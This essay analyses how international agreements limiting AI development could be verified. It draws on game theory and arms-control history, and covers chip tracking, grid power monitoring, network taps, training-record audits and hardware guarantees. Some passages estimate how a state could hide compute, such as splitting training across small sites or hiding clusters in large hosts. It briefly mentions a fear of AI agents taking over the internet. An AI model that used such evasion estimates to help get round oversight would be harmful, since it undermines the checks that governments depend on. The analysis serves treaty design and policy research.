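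A better test for cheating can produce less convincing alarms. O'Neill explains why in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*. An inspector has more reason to trust evidence from a reliable system, but also more reason to doubt that the other side would dare to cheat under it. Suppose a better test catches 95% of cheaters, accuses only 5% of honest developers, and deters enough cheating that the chance of it falls from 5% to 1%. Only 16% of its alarms are then correct, half the figure for the old test. During the Cold War, American officials wanted unambiguous evidence of Soviet compliance. By O'Neill's reasoning, this demand could have led them to reject a system that deterred violations better, because its evidence would look less clear.

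### Punishing a rival that has done nothing wrong

In the repeated game above, one detected breach triggered the harshest possible response, a permanent race. If inspections can produce false alarms, that response eventually ends every agreement. For example, if inspectors report monthly and accuse an honest party 10% of the time, there is a 72% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

Economists faced this problem when studying cartels. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, model companies that have secretly agreed to limit production and keep prices high. Each company sees the market price but not what the others produce, so a low price may mean that somebody has cheated or that customers bought less. Whenever the price falls below a set level, the companies compete hard for a fixed time, then go back to limiting production.

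This threat stops every company from cheating, yet price wars still break out whenever demand is weak. By then every company can work out that nobody cheated. They have to fight the price war anyway, because if they excused low prices, each would start to cheat.

The same idea can be applied to the payoffs used here, with a weight of 0.9, a 90% chance of detecting cheating and a 10% chance of a false alarm in each period. If one alarm starts a permanent race, the agreement is worth 20.5 to each side. If an alarm starts a race of only two periods, the shortest that deters cheating, the agreement is worth 27.1, not far below the 30 it would be worth without false alarms. Even if neither side cheated, however, false alarms would keep them racing about a sixth of the time.

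In theory this is a much better way to run an agreement, but it only partly applies to AI. A cartel can return to its old prices after a price war, but developers that race for two periods end up with more capable models and keep what they have learned. If one undetected breakout could be decisive, a short race afterwards is no punishment. A government would also find it politically difficult to resume a dangerous race against a rival it believed to be honest. It would be safer to respond to a first alarm with a closer inspection, and to resume racing only if that inspection also pointed to cheating or the other side refused to let inspectors in.

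### A treaty with inspections and one without

New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It entered into force on 5 February 2011. According to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012), each side could carry out up to 18 on-site inspections a year, ten at sites with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START* reports that both countries used all 18 in the first year, and that together they exchanged 1,800 notifications about matters such as bomber movements.

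The inspections at deployed sites followed Dresher's logic closely. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017) explains that inspectors came at short notice, chose one missile and counted its warheads. If one missile in ten had carried extra warheads, ten random checks in a year would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one. If one in 50 had, the chance would have been only 18%. Such a system is much better at finding large violations than small ones, which is a sensible priority when a few extra warheads make little military difference. It would suit AI less well if a single hidden project could be decisive.

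The annual quota had the weakness described above, because a host that had counted 18 visits knew no more were due until the next treaty year. Satellites and the regular exchange of data made the weakness less serious than it would have been in Dresher's game.

None of this kept the treaty in force. The two countries stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026). Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that by August the United States had shown no interest in Russia's offer to keep the main limits temporarily, and wanted a better agreement that included China.

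At the end of September, the United States and Russia still had no nuclear arms control treaty in force between them, and a Kremlin spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In November, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Agreeing on that need does not set any limits that could be inspected.

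The Biological Weapons Convention has lasted much longer but worked much less well. It opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975 and has no expiry date. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspection system. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that look after the treaty's official documents. It nevertheless expanded its weapons programme after signing, partly through Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged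 the programme only in 1992.

An effective penalty was missing, as well as detection. The United States publicly raised its suspicions about Sverdlovsk in 1980 but did not restart the biological weapons programme it had ended in 1969, and few people would wish that it had. In terms of the threshold, a suspected cheater still received close to T. If being caught does not reduce the cheater's payoff, no probability of detection is high enough to deter cheating, so inspectors alone would not have solved the problem.

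Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. In December 2022, the convention's members created a working group, which returned to verification.

Inspections are unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two treaties. New START had two parties and covered missiles that are large, few and easy to count. The convention covers work that can be done in an ordinary laboratory in almost any country, with equipment that also makes vaccines. Governments tend to agree to inspections where inspecting is easy, so the treaties that have inspections would probably have seen less secret cheating even without them.

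## Choosing what to inspect in AI development

Inspectors trying to catch half of all breaches, or nine in ten, can examine the traces that AI development leaves in chips, buildings, electricity use, computer records and people's memories. Each kind of trace exposes some violations and misses others.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early scheme that later work still draws on. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in their memory. Developers would keep enough records to show how they had trained it, and governments would monitor chip sales so that nobody could gather a large untracked stock.

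*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into checking that declared chips are doing what their owner claims and checking that nobody is running a large number of undeclared ones. It describes six layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, but they expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems.

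In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly judged that states could not yet verify rules about the computations in data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made the problem hard by assuming that developers can train models across many small sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, and that a treaty might have to cover even secret military uses.

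Methods also differ in whose consent they need, which is how *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts them.

| What inspectors look at | Who must agree | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales | Chipmakers and their governments | Sales records exist, but most chips cannot prove where they are |
| Large data centres, by satellite | Nobody | In use |
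| Electricity use | Utilities and the host government | In use against power theft, untried for AI treaties |
| Work on declared chips | The owner and its government | Designs, simulations and small tests |
| Models and training records | The developer | Research protocols |
| Staff | The host government | Quick to set up, with unknown effectiveness |
| Foreign intelligence | Nobody | In use |

### Chip production and sales

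Production is the easiest stage to watch because so few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed.

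Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten treat that million as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

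Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running constantly at 40% of their theoretical speed, would complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in two years. That is the largest run allowed in two of the four treaty proposals whose limits Koopmanschap and Barten compare. At the same rate, a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would finish in five months, and a million chips would finish in about two weeks.

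A sales register records who bought a chip but not where it is now. One remedy is for a trusted server to send the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometres of the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that manufacturers could add this location check through a firmware update. The Chip Security Act, an American bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

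Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, is less hopeful about chips already in use. Chips without suitable firmware cannot get the check, and this gap will last as long as they remain useful. *The Closing Window* (2026) therefore urges governments to act before chips spread further, by limiting direct sales to small buyers and offering these buyers remote access to large data centres instead.

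### Data centres and their power use

A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A data centre with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment that resembles a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

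Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with at least 10,000 chips are mostly detectable if nobody hides them, but they cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public information, so intelligence agencies may do better.

A developer could also split a training run among many small sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model and occasionally exchanges updates with the others. Parshall examines whether the American power grid would reveal such sites. The smallest has 16 chips, the most that a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would leave unregistered. It draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 households. Few businesses use power so steadily. Of 796 measured buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only six had a similarly steady load.

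Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing electricity at an estimated 4,000 sites. The utility BC Hydro compared the power entering each part of its network with the total on customers' meters, and cut annual theft by more than 80%.

Chips that share an electricity meter with a much larger business are harder to spot, so inspectors would have to visit possible hosts at random. The table gives Parshall's estimates, rounded, of how many visits they would need for a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years.

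| Size of the training run | 16-chip sites needed | Visits per year | 2,048-chip sites needed | Visits per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 13 | 24,100 | 1 | 330 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 131 | 2,650 | 1 | 330 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 1,313 | 270 | 12 | 80 |

American workplace-safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year, so these numbers are feasible. If the evader chose the worst sites for the inspectors, hiding small clusters inside very large hosts, finding the three runs would take about 40,000, 6,700 and 800 visits a year. The smallest run is the hardest to find because it needs the fewest sites.

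A limit on memory helps too. If the draft treaty's limit of 1,280 gigabytes applied to every unregistered 16-chip site, the largest run would need nearly 34,000 sites instead of 1,313.

These estimates assume that a visit never misses hidden chips and that every host uses at least five times as much power as the chips it hides. If visits missed hidden chips half the time, inspectors would need to make twice as many. Parshall chose a two-year run because a longer one would not be worth starting, even under a treaty that had slowed progress in chips and algorithms. At today's pace, the longest run worth starting is about four and a half months. But an evader who had to finish that quickly would need about five times as many small sites, so the required number of visits per year would hardly change.

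Parshall's method assumes, above all, that inspectors can trust the meters. It could help a government police its own companies. But a government with a secret programme could falsify its utilities' data or generate the power off the grid, which the study leaves out. Foreign inspectors would need their own meters and the right to visit sites at short notice.

### Work on declared chips

Outsiders can't tell what a data centre's chips are computing, even when the building is in plain view. Some leading AI chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which keeps data secret during processing and lets a chip prove which code it is running. Harack and colleagues would use it to produce cryptographic commitments, short strings that commit a developer to a piece of data without revealing it. The developer would later reveal the data inside a neutral data centre that both sides had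 built and checked. Software there would test whether the work had followed the rules and report only the result.

Devices on the network could produce the same commitments. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only several months of focused work, whereas new features inside chips would take several years to spread. Using features inside chips is difficult partly because nobody can inspect an advanced chip's full structure without destroying it.

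Network taps look affordable. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the centre's price, and that taps on the much heavier traffic inside it would cost 0.2% to 1.5%. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device to capture this traffic, and MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* adds a way to check random samples of it on isolated computers, but both are still designs.

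Researchers have done more testing with power sensors. In training, thousands of chips calculate and exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference (running a finished model to answer requests) lacks this rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector for the rhythm and estimated what it would cost an operator to hide it, but they used simulated power data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used measurements from a real Nvidia H200, including some taken while training was hidden within declared inference. These measurements are better evidence, although checking one chip is much easier than checking a data centre full of them.

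Inspectors can also use sensors to check whether a data centre's declared work accounts for all its computing. If the meters imply that the data centre ran at full capacity and the declared jobs account for only 80% of that, the owner has to explain the rest. Even small errors matter, because in a country with a million declared chips, an error of 2% is enough to hide the 20,000 chips that could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in two years.

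### Models and training records

A snapshot of the kind Shavit proposed shows which model was on a chip but not how the developer produced it. To show how, the developer saves copies of the model throughout training, and inspectors rerun randomly chosen stretches to see whether each copy leads to the next. The developer has to commit to its records before it learns which stretches the inspectors will pick. If 1% of the stretches are false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one.

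However, rerunning the same training does not give exactly the same numbers. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that small differences in software can change the result, so a mismatch proves nothing. The protocol in *OVIG* (2026) therefore accepts any rerun that falls within a margin set by experiment. But it is meant for a customer who specifies a training job in advance and pays someone else to do it. In a treaty between rivals, the developer would write the specification itself and could choose one that hid something. Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how inspectors could test for data and code designed to pass a partial rerun.

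*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares other methods, which have different weaknesses. Secure areas on a chip are fast but require trust in the manufacturer. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs, do not require this trust but take a lot of computation. Rerunning parts of the training takes little computation but gives only statistical evidence. All these methods test a run that the developer has declared, so they cannot detect an undeclared run on other chips.

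### Staff and whistleblowers

Employees may know why their company ordered extra chips or what a team with a vague name is doing. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the simplest layers to set up, though their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

Suppose each person who knows about a secret programme has a 1% chance per year of reporting it. The chance of at least one report within a year is 87% if 200 people know, and under 10% if ten know. By Parshall's estimate, one or two full-time technicians could maintain about 130 small sites, but electricians, internet providers and the staff of the host businesses might also notice the equipment.

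A government that vets or threatens people can make all of them less willing to report, so the true figure could be much lower than this calculation suggests. Harack and colleagues would use whistleblower programmes alongside technical checks but would not make an agreement depend on whistleblowers. This seems right for secret state projects. For companies in countries with strong legal protections, though, whistleblowers may be the best source for some years.

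### Intelligence from outside

Rival governments will spy on each other's AI programmes whatever a treaty says. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that intelligence agencies have identified undeclared nuclear facilities for the IAEA to investigate. To find undeclared AI projects, they could look for unexplained buildings, front companies and researchers who suddenly change their habits.

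Intelligence gathering is most useful for finding what the other side has not declared. Harack and colleagues doubt that it could give a reliable, continuous view of all the computations in a rival's data centres. A government that accuses another of cheating may also be unable to show its evidence without exposing the source, which makes it hard to persuade third countries to impose a penalty.

### What remains hard to see

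Estimates of how much a secret programme could achieve vary. Rodriguez and Cox summarise Plan A, a proposal for a verified deal between the United States and China. The proposal estimates that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centres that their owners could declare, and concludes that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects. But the remaining 1% of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000. If somebody could combine them all, and they were as fast as H100s, they would finish a run of 10²⁷ operations in under eleven weeks.

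Under a full pause, a covert project only has to get past the point where the open projects stopped, so whether it could keep pace with them is also the wrong test. *additional research for plan a* acknowledges substantial uncertainty about covert projects. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues more confidently that a combination of methods makes a distributed operation highly unlikely to stay secret.

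Better algorithms weaken all these checks because they let a developer build the same model with fewer chips. In Parshall's table, a tenfold improvement cuts a run from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵ and raises the visits needed to find 16-chip sites from about 2,650 a year to 24,100. A tenfold improvement would take about two years at today's rate of progress, which Parshall puts at threefold a year, and nearly six at the 50% a year that Parshall assumes under a treaty. A better algorithm may be a short piece of code that inspectors have no way to find. They can restrict the large experiments that test new ideas, but a small team could still make progress on a few unregistered chips.

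Research done by AI is probably the hardest activity to separate from ordinary business. When a model writes code for its developer's next training run, the chips do the same kind of work as when it writes code for a customer. A power sensor that can distinguish training from inference would correctly register inference in both cases. Amodei's proposed speed limit depends on telling the research apart from the customer work.

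Harack and colleagues suggest some checks that might help. A developer could commit to a record of every request and answer, and inspectors could then examine a random sample. The agreement could also cap the computing power available to any one user, but inspectors would have to confirm who the users are, because otherwise a developer could pose as thousands of customers. Reading requests would expose customers' secrets unless software read them confidentially.

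### How weak checks add up

No single method is good enough for a serious agreement, so inspectors would have to use several. Suppose three checks each catch 30% of breaches and are independent, meaning that a failure of one does not make the others more likely to fail. The chance that all three miss a breach is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so together they catch about 66%. With the payoffs used earlier, inspectors had to catch half of all breaches to deter a one-off breach, so the three checks could deter one together even though none could alone.

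Now suppose half of all violations happen at secret sites where none of the checks works, and each check finds 60% of the rest. Each check still finds 30% of all violations, but the three together find only ½ × (1 − 0.4³), or 47%, which is no longer enough. Adding more checks of the same kind could not raise the total above 50%. In the extreme case, where all three always succeed or fail together, the total stays at 30%.

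A second sensor in a declared data centre may add less than a weaker method that can find undeclared data centres. Baker and colleagues describe their six layers of verification as largely independent, but some share weaknesses. Network taps and power sensors may depend on the same trusted computers to analyse their data, and a government that intimidates its engineers weakens both whistleblowing and interviews. Harack and colleagues suggest running chip-based and network-based checks in parallel because they rely on different hardware.

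Using more checks also produces more false alarms. If three independent checks each wrongly flag 5% of honest developers, about 14% will be flagged at least once.

### Hardware that reports and hardware that enforces

Governments that want verification hardware must also decide whether it should only report what chips do or block forbidden work too. Aarne and Petrie compare the two options for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a proposed system in which an extra processor sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. With reporting hardware, owners can run whatever they like but must prove to others what they ran, and others can retaliate if an owner refuses. With enforcing hardware, the chip might block training of a model above a certain size until the model had passed safety checks. The rules would change only if all participating states, or a large majority, approved.

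Aarne and Petrie think reporting would probably make an agreement more stable than enforcement would, even though enforcement sounds safer because no government can abandon the rules overnight. They judge each design by how much defecting first would raise a side's chance of winning the race, and the smaller the increase, the better. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 1, winning is worth W, and losing is worth nothing. A race ends in catastrophe with probability q, and if it doesn't, the first side to defect wins with probability v. Defecting is then worth W × (1 − q) × v, and the agreement is stable if this is less than 1. With q at 10%, v must be below 0.74 if W is 1.5, and below 0.56 if W is 2.

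Under a reporting system, the other side can drop its restrictions as soon as it discovers a breach, which keeps v close to one half. Under an enforcing system, a state that has secretly found a way to unlock its chips can race while its rival's chips are still locked. Suppose W is 1.5, q is 10%, and an undetected defector wins 90% of the time under either system. If a detected defector wins 50% of the time under reporting and 70% under enforcement, inspectors have to detect 40% of breaches to keep the reporting agreement stable and 80% to keep the enforcing one stable.

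This comparison leaves out the breaches that enforcement would prevent. If the locks were very hard to break, preventing breaches could matter more than the defector's head start. The model also sets the value of losing to 0, the same as a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3 instead, the limit on v would fall from 0.74 to 0.68.

The case for enforcing limits, rather than relying on reporting, is stronger if a brief breach could be decisive, because the rival would have no time to respond. In 2025 Aarne and Petrie considered such a breach implausible, since the decisive act might have to be completed within hours. That objection is less convincing against Amodei's fear that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet. A reporting system also leaves huge numbers of unrestricted chips ready for use, so if it collapsed, a race could follow very suddenly.

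Both designs depend on inspectors finding chips that someone has altered. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one in every thousand finished devices at random. This would have a 63% chance of catching at least one device if someone had altered 1,000, but less than a 10% chance if they had altered only 100. Random testing therefore protects much better against a large secret training run than against the theft of a model, for which one altered device may be enough.

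Reporting hardware is also easier to specify than hardware that enforces rules entirely by itself. An enforcing chip would need a program that could decide whether any given computation was dangerous, and much of the danger depends on what people later do with the result. An alternative is to require several parties to approve a training run cryptographically before it starts, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no prototype of such a system.

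## Weighing what inspections give away

An inspector who checks how a data centre uses its chips may also learn how the developer trains its models and where an attacker could do the most damage. The calculations so far have left out this risk, which may lead a government to refuse an inspection even when it would pass.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that countries seldom limit their weapons mainly because of what inspections would give away. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals that agreed to arm less could often keep the same balance of power for less money. Fear that the other side will cheat in secret is the usual explanation for their failure to agree, but it doesn't explain why they keep out inspectors, who could remove that fear if they were free to go wherever they liked.

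In Coe and Vaynman's model, country B can try to arm in secret, and country A wants to prevent this. A rewards B for not arming. If A catches B arming, it can withdraw the reward, attack, or build up its own forces. B decides whether to admit inspectors. If B admits them, A is more likely to notice an attempt to arm, but what the inspectors see may also help A in a war or an arms race.

If A's spies and satellites are good enough to deter B from cheating, the two countries can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise, inspectors must see enough to deter B, but so little that A would still rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions, and then there is no deal, although both countries would gain from one. A cannot fix this by promising not to use the information, because nothing would hold it to the promise.

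In the model, if inspections revealed only whether B was arming, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly A could respond. A would learn of a breach at once and respond at least as quickly as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by signing. This assumes that A stays equally ready to respond, which would not be true of an AI developer that had dispersed its researchers during a pause.

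### A worked example

Let t be the transparency of an inspection, measured as the chance that it catches a breach. Suppose deterrence requires a t of at least 0.5, and mutual restraint is worth 2 more to each side than a race, as in the first payoff table. Suppose also that the inspected side loses 4t² in security, so doubling t quadruples the loss. At t = 0.5 the loss is 1, and the deal leaves each side better off. Each would accept inspections up to a t of about 0.71, where the loss equals the gain from restraint.

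If transparency t causes a loss of 10t², the loss at t = 0.5 is 2.5, which is more than restraint is worth. Neither side would accept a transparency above about 0.45, which is too low to deter cheating, so there is no deal. The table shows four changes that would make a deal possible.

| Change | Transparency needed | Security loss | Gain from restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
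| Better equipment cuts the loss by a quarter | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| Satellites independently catch 20% of breaches | 0.375 | 1.4 | 2 |
| A detected cheater also loses 4 through sanctions | 0.25 | 0.6 | 2 |
| A mutual race becomes worse (R falls from 1 to 0) | 0.4 | 1.6 | 3 |

The example simplifies Coe and Vaynman's model by treating the harm from exposure as fixed. In the model, the harm comes from what the other side is tempted to do with the information.

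### What happened in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, a United Nations commission called UNSCOM sent inspectors to Iraq to make sure it gave up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had strong reasons to cheat, since such weapons would have changed the balance of power and it still had the people who knew how to make them. American intelligence could not monitor Iraq well enough from outside. Iraq had concealed much of its nuclear programme before the war, and most of its biological programme came to light only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Only very intrusive inspections could have reassured the United States.

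The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam while inspectors searched Iraq for weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office concealed the weapons programmes and protected Saddam, so its answers to questions about weapons could reveal how to get past his guards. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

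CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* relayed a Washington Post report that American agents posing as UN inspectors had spied on Iraq's military for three years. The White House acknowledged gathering intelligence but said it did so to support UNSCOM. The Arms Control Association cited reports that the information helped the United States choose targets for air strikes in December 1998. A senior intelligence official told Time that the information had "helped us only moderately". But Saddam had to decide whether to admit inspectors without knowing how useful their information would be.

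Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) concludes that inspectors had largely disarmed the country but nobody outside Iraq was convinced. American officials took Iraq's obstruction of the inspectors as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

This is good evidence that fear of exposure shaped Iraq's behaviour in the later 1990s, but weaker evidence for Coe and Vaynman's further claim that there would have been no war without this fear. In the early 1990s Iraq was hiding real programmes, and it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. Its leaders also came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. A deal could have failed for that reason even if the inspectors had leaked nothing.

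Between the world wars, Britain did not want arms inspectors to discover how weak it was. The great powers limited their large warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow the years of work on a battleship, but limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors. The Admiralty wrote in 1932 that some stocks had fallen to a "dangerously low level", and ministers worried that France would stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it. An AI developer that has exaggerated its progress to investors or allies could object to inspections for a similar reason.

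Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries, but that figure does not measure how much of the spending better-designed inspections could have prevented. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that the design of inspections matters only if rivals are willing to bargain. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, adds domestic politics to the explanation. According to New Books Network's summary, uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make an agreement possible.

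### Where AI falls on two scales

How much an inspection gives away depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) rates 24 military technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which depends on factors such as the technology's appearance and how quickly its owner could convert it. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and that closer look exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

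| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: several treaties | Warships and aircraft: treaties with restricted inspections or none |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: a treaty with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and modern satellites: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". Of the five technologies there, only modern biotechnology has an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

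A technology can move between these groups. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in hardened silos, while the space rockets were larger and flew from well-known sites. The American and Soviet governments then agreed to limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the changes to the missiles and space rockets. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, governments could make AI easier to inspect by keeping different kinds of work visibly separate.

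A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet Union therefore wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove that they would not use it as a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could disclose too much about American military and civilian spacecraft.

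Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. The same model can summarise contracts or intelligence reports, and any sign of its purpose is likely to be deep inside the system. Companies and armed forces are also building AI into so many other things that looking inside one system could expose many more. They conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges", and suggest that governments regulate what others do with AI instead of what they possess. As they admit, this means responding only after the damage is done, which would be too late if the damage were a loss of control over AI.

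Their conclusion is persuasive for a ban on military uses, but it is too sweeping for limits on AI as a whole. Inspectors enforcing a cap on every large training run would not need to know what each model was for, but the cap would also hurt civilian users. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the interwar years. The great powers could have made armies easier to limit by banning all motorised vehicles, including civilian ones, but the loss to their economies might have been too great.

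### Would the most advanced systems be easier to inspect?

Katzke and Futerman accept the pessimistic view of AI in general but think superintelligence is an exception. A project to build it would need the largest data centres, and no economy can depend on a system that does not exist yet. Governments could protect many of their secrets by training such systems at separate sites from those that run military AI. Katzke and Futerman also think the benefit of avoiding a race would be large enough to make some exposure acceptable.

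The argument from size is the best of these, but Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could undermine it. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as Parshall estimated, a training run that needed 100,000 chips in December 2024, when they wrote, would need about 11,000 two years later.

It is more doubtful that work on superintelligence is separate from ordinary commercial use. The leading companies train a general model, sell it, and use it to help build the next one. A data centre that might eventually produce superintelligence is therefore likely to hold a company's most valuable commercial secrets. Inspectors would have to examine the chips, code and staff that would produce superintelligence, and these are already part of the economy even if superintelligence is not.

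A worse race makes restraint more valuable, as in the last row of the worked example's table. But if superintelligence promised a decisive advantage, a stolen training method would also be worth more, so the security loss from inspections would rise. A ban on the most advanced systems looks easier to verify if inspectors only have to count and locate chips, but little easier if they also have to find out what the chips are doing.

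### How inspectors can learn less

Counting weapons from outside a facility has the best record. During talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States demanded inspections of Soviet missile facilities at any time and place. American officials later realised that they could not accept the same inspections, and the two sides settled for having American inspectors watch only one Soviet factory. A sensor there showed whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but the risk of discovery was high enough for both sides to sign in 1987.

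For AI, the closest equivalents are counting chips as they leave the factory and measuring the total power a data centre uses. Neither requires access to a model. But the missile sensor worked because banned and permitted missiles were physically different, whereas banned and permitted training runs can use the same chips and the same amount of power.

Another option is a third party that sees everything and reports only whether each side is complying. The IAEA does this for civilian nuclear programmes. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use the agency's inspectors for industrial espionage, but also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. Vaynman and Volpe think countries accepted the inspectors largely because a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. An AI data centre could reveal much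 more.

UNSCOM was also supposed to be a neutral third party. After the reports of spying, a UN panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments (Arms Control Association, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). That would remove one route for spies, though a government could still recruit a UN employee. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, and a new agency would probably have to hire many of its experts from the companies it inspected.

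Equipment that both sides build or check together, such as the network taps and neutral data centre described earlier, could reduce the need to trust people. But each side would need to be sure the other had not hidden a back door in it, and Baker and colleagues list checking a finished chip against its published design as an unsolved problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that governments might spend billions of dollars to defeat such checks. A data centre that analysed both sides' secrets would be an obvious target.

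Nuclear scientists have tested equipment designed to confirm that an object is a warhead without revealing how the warhead works, but no treaty has relied on it yet. Most of the equivalent equipment for AI has only been proposed.

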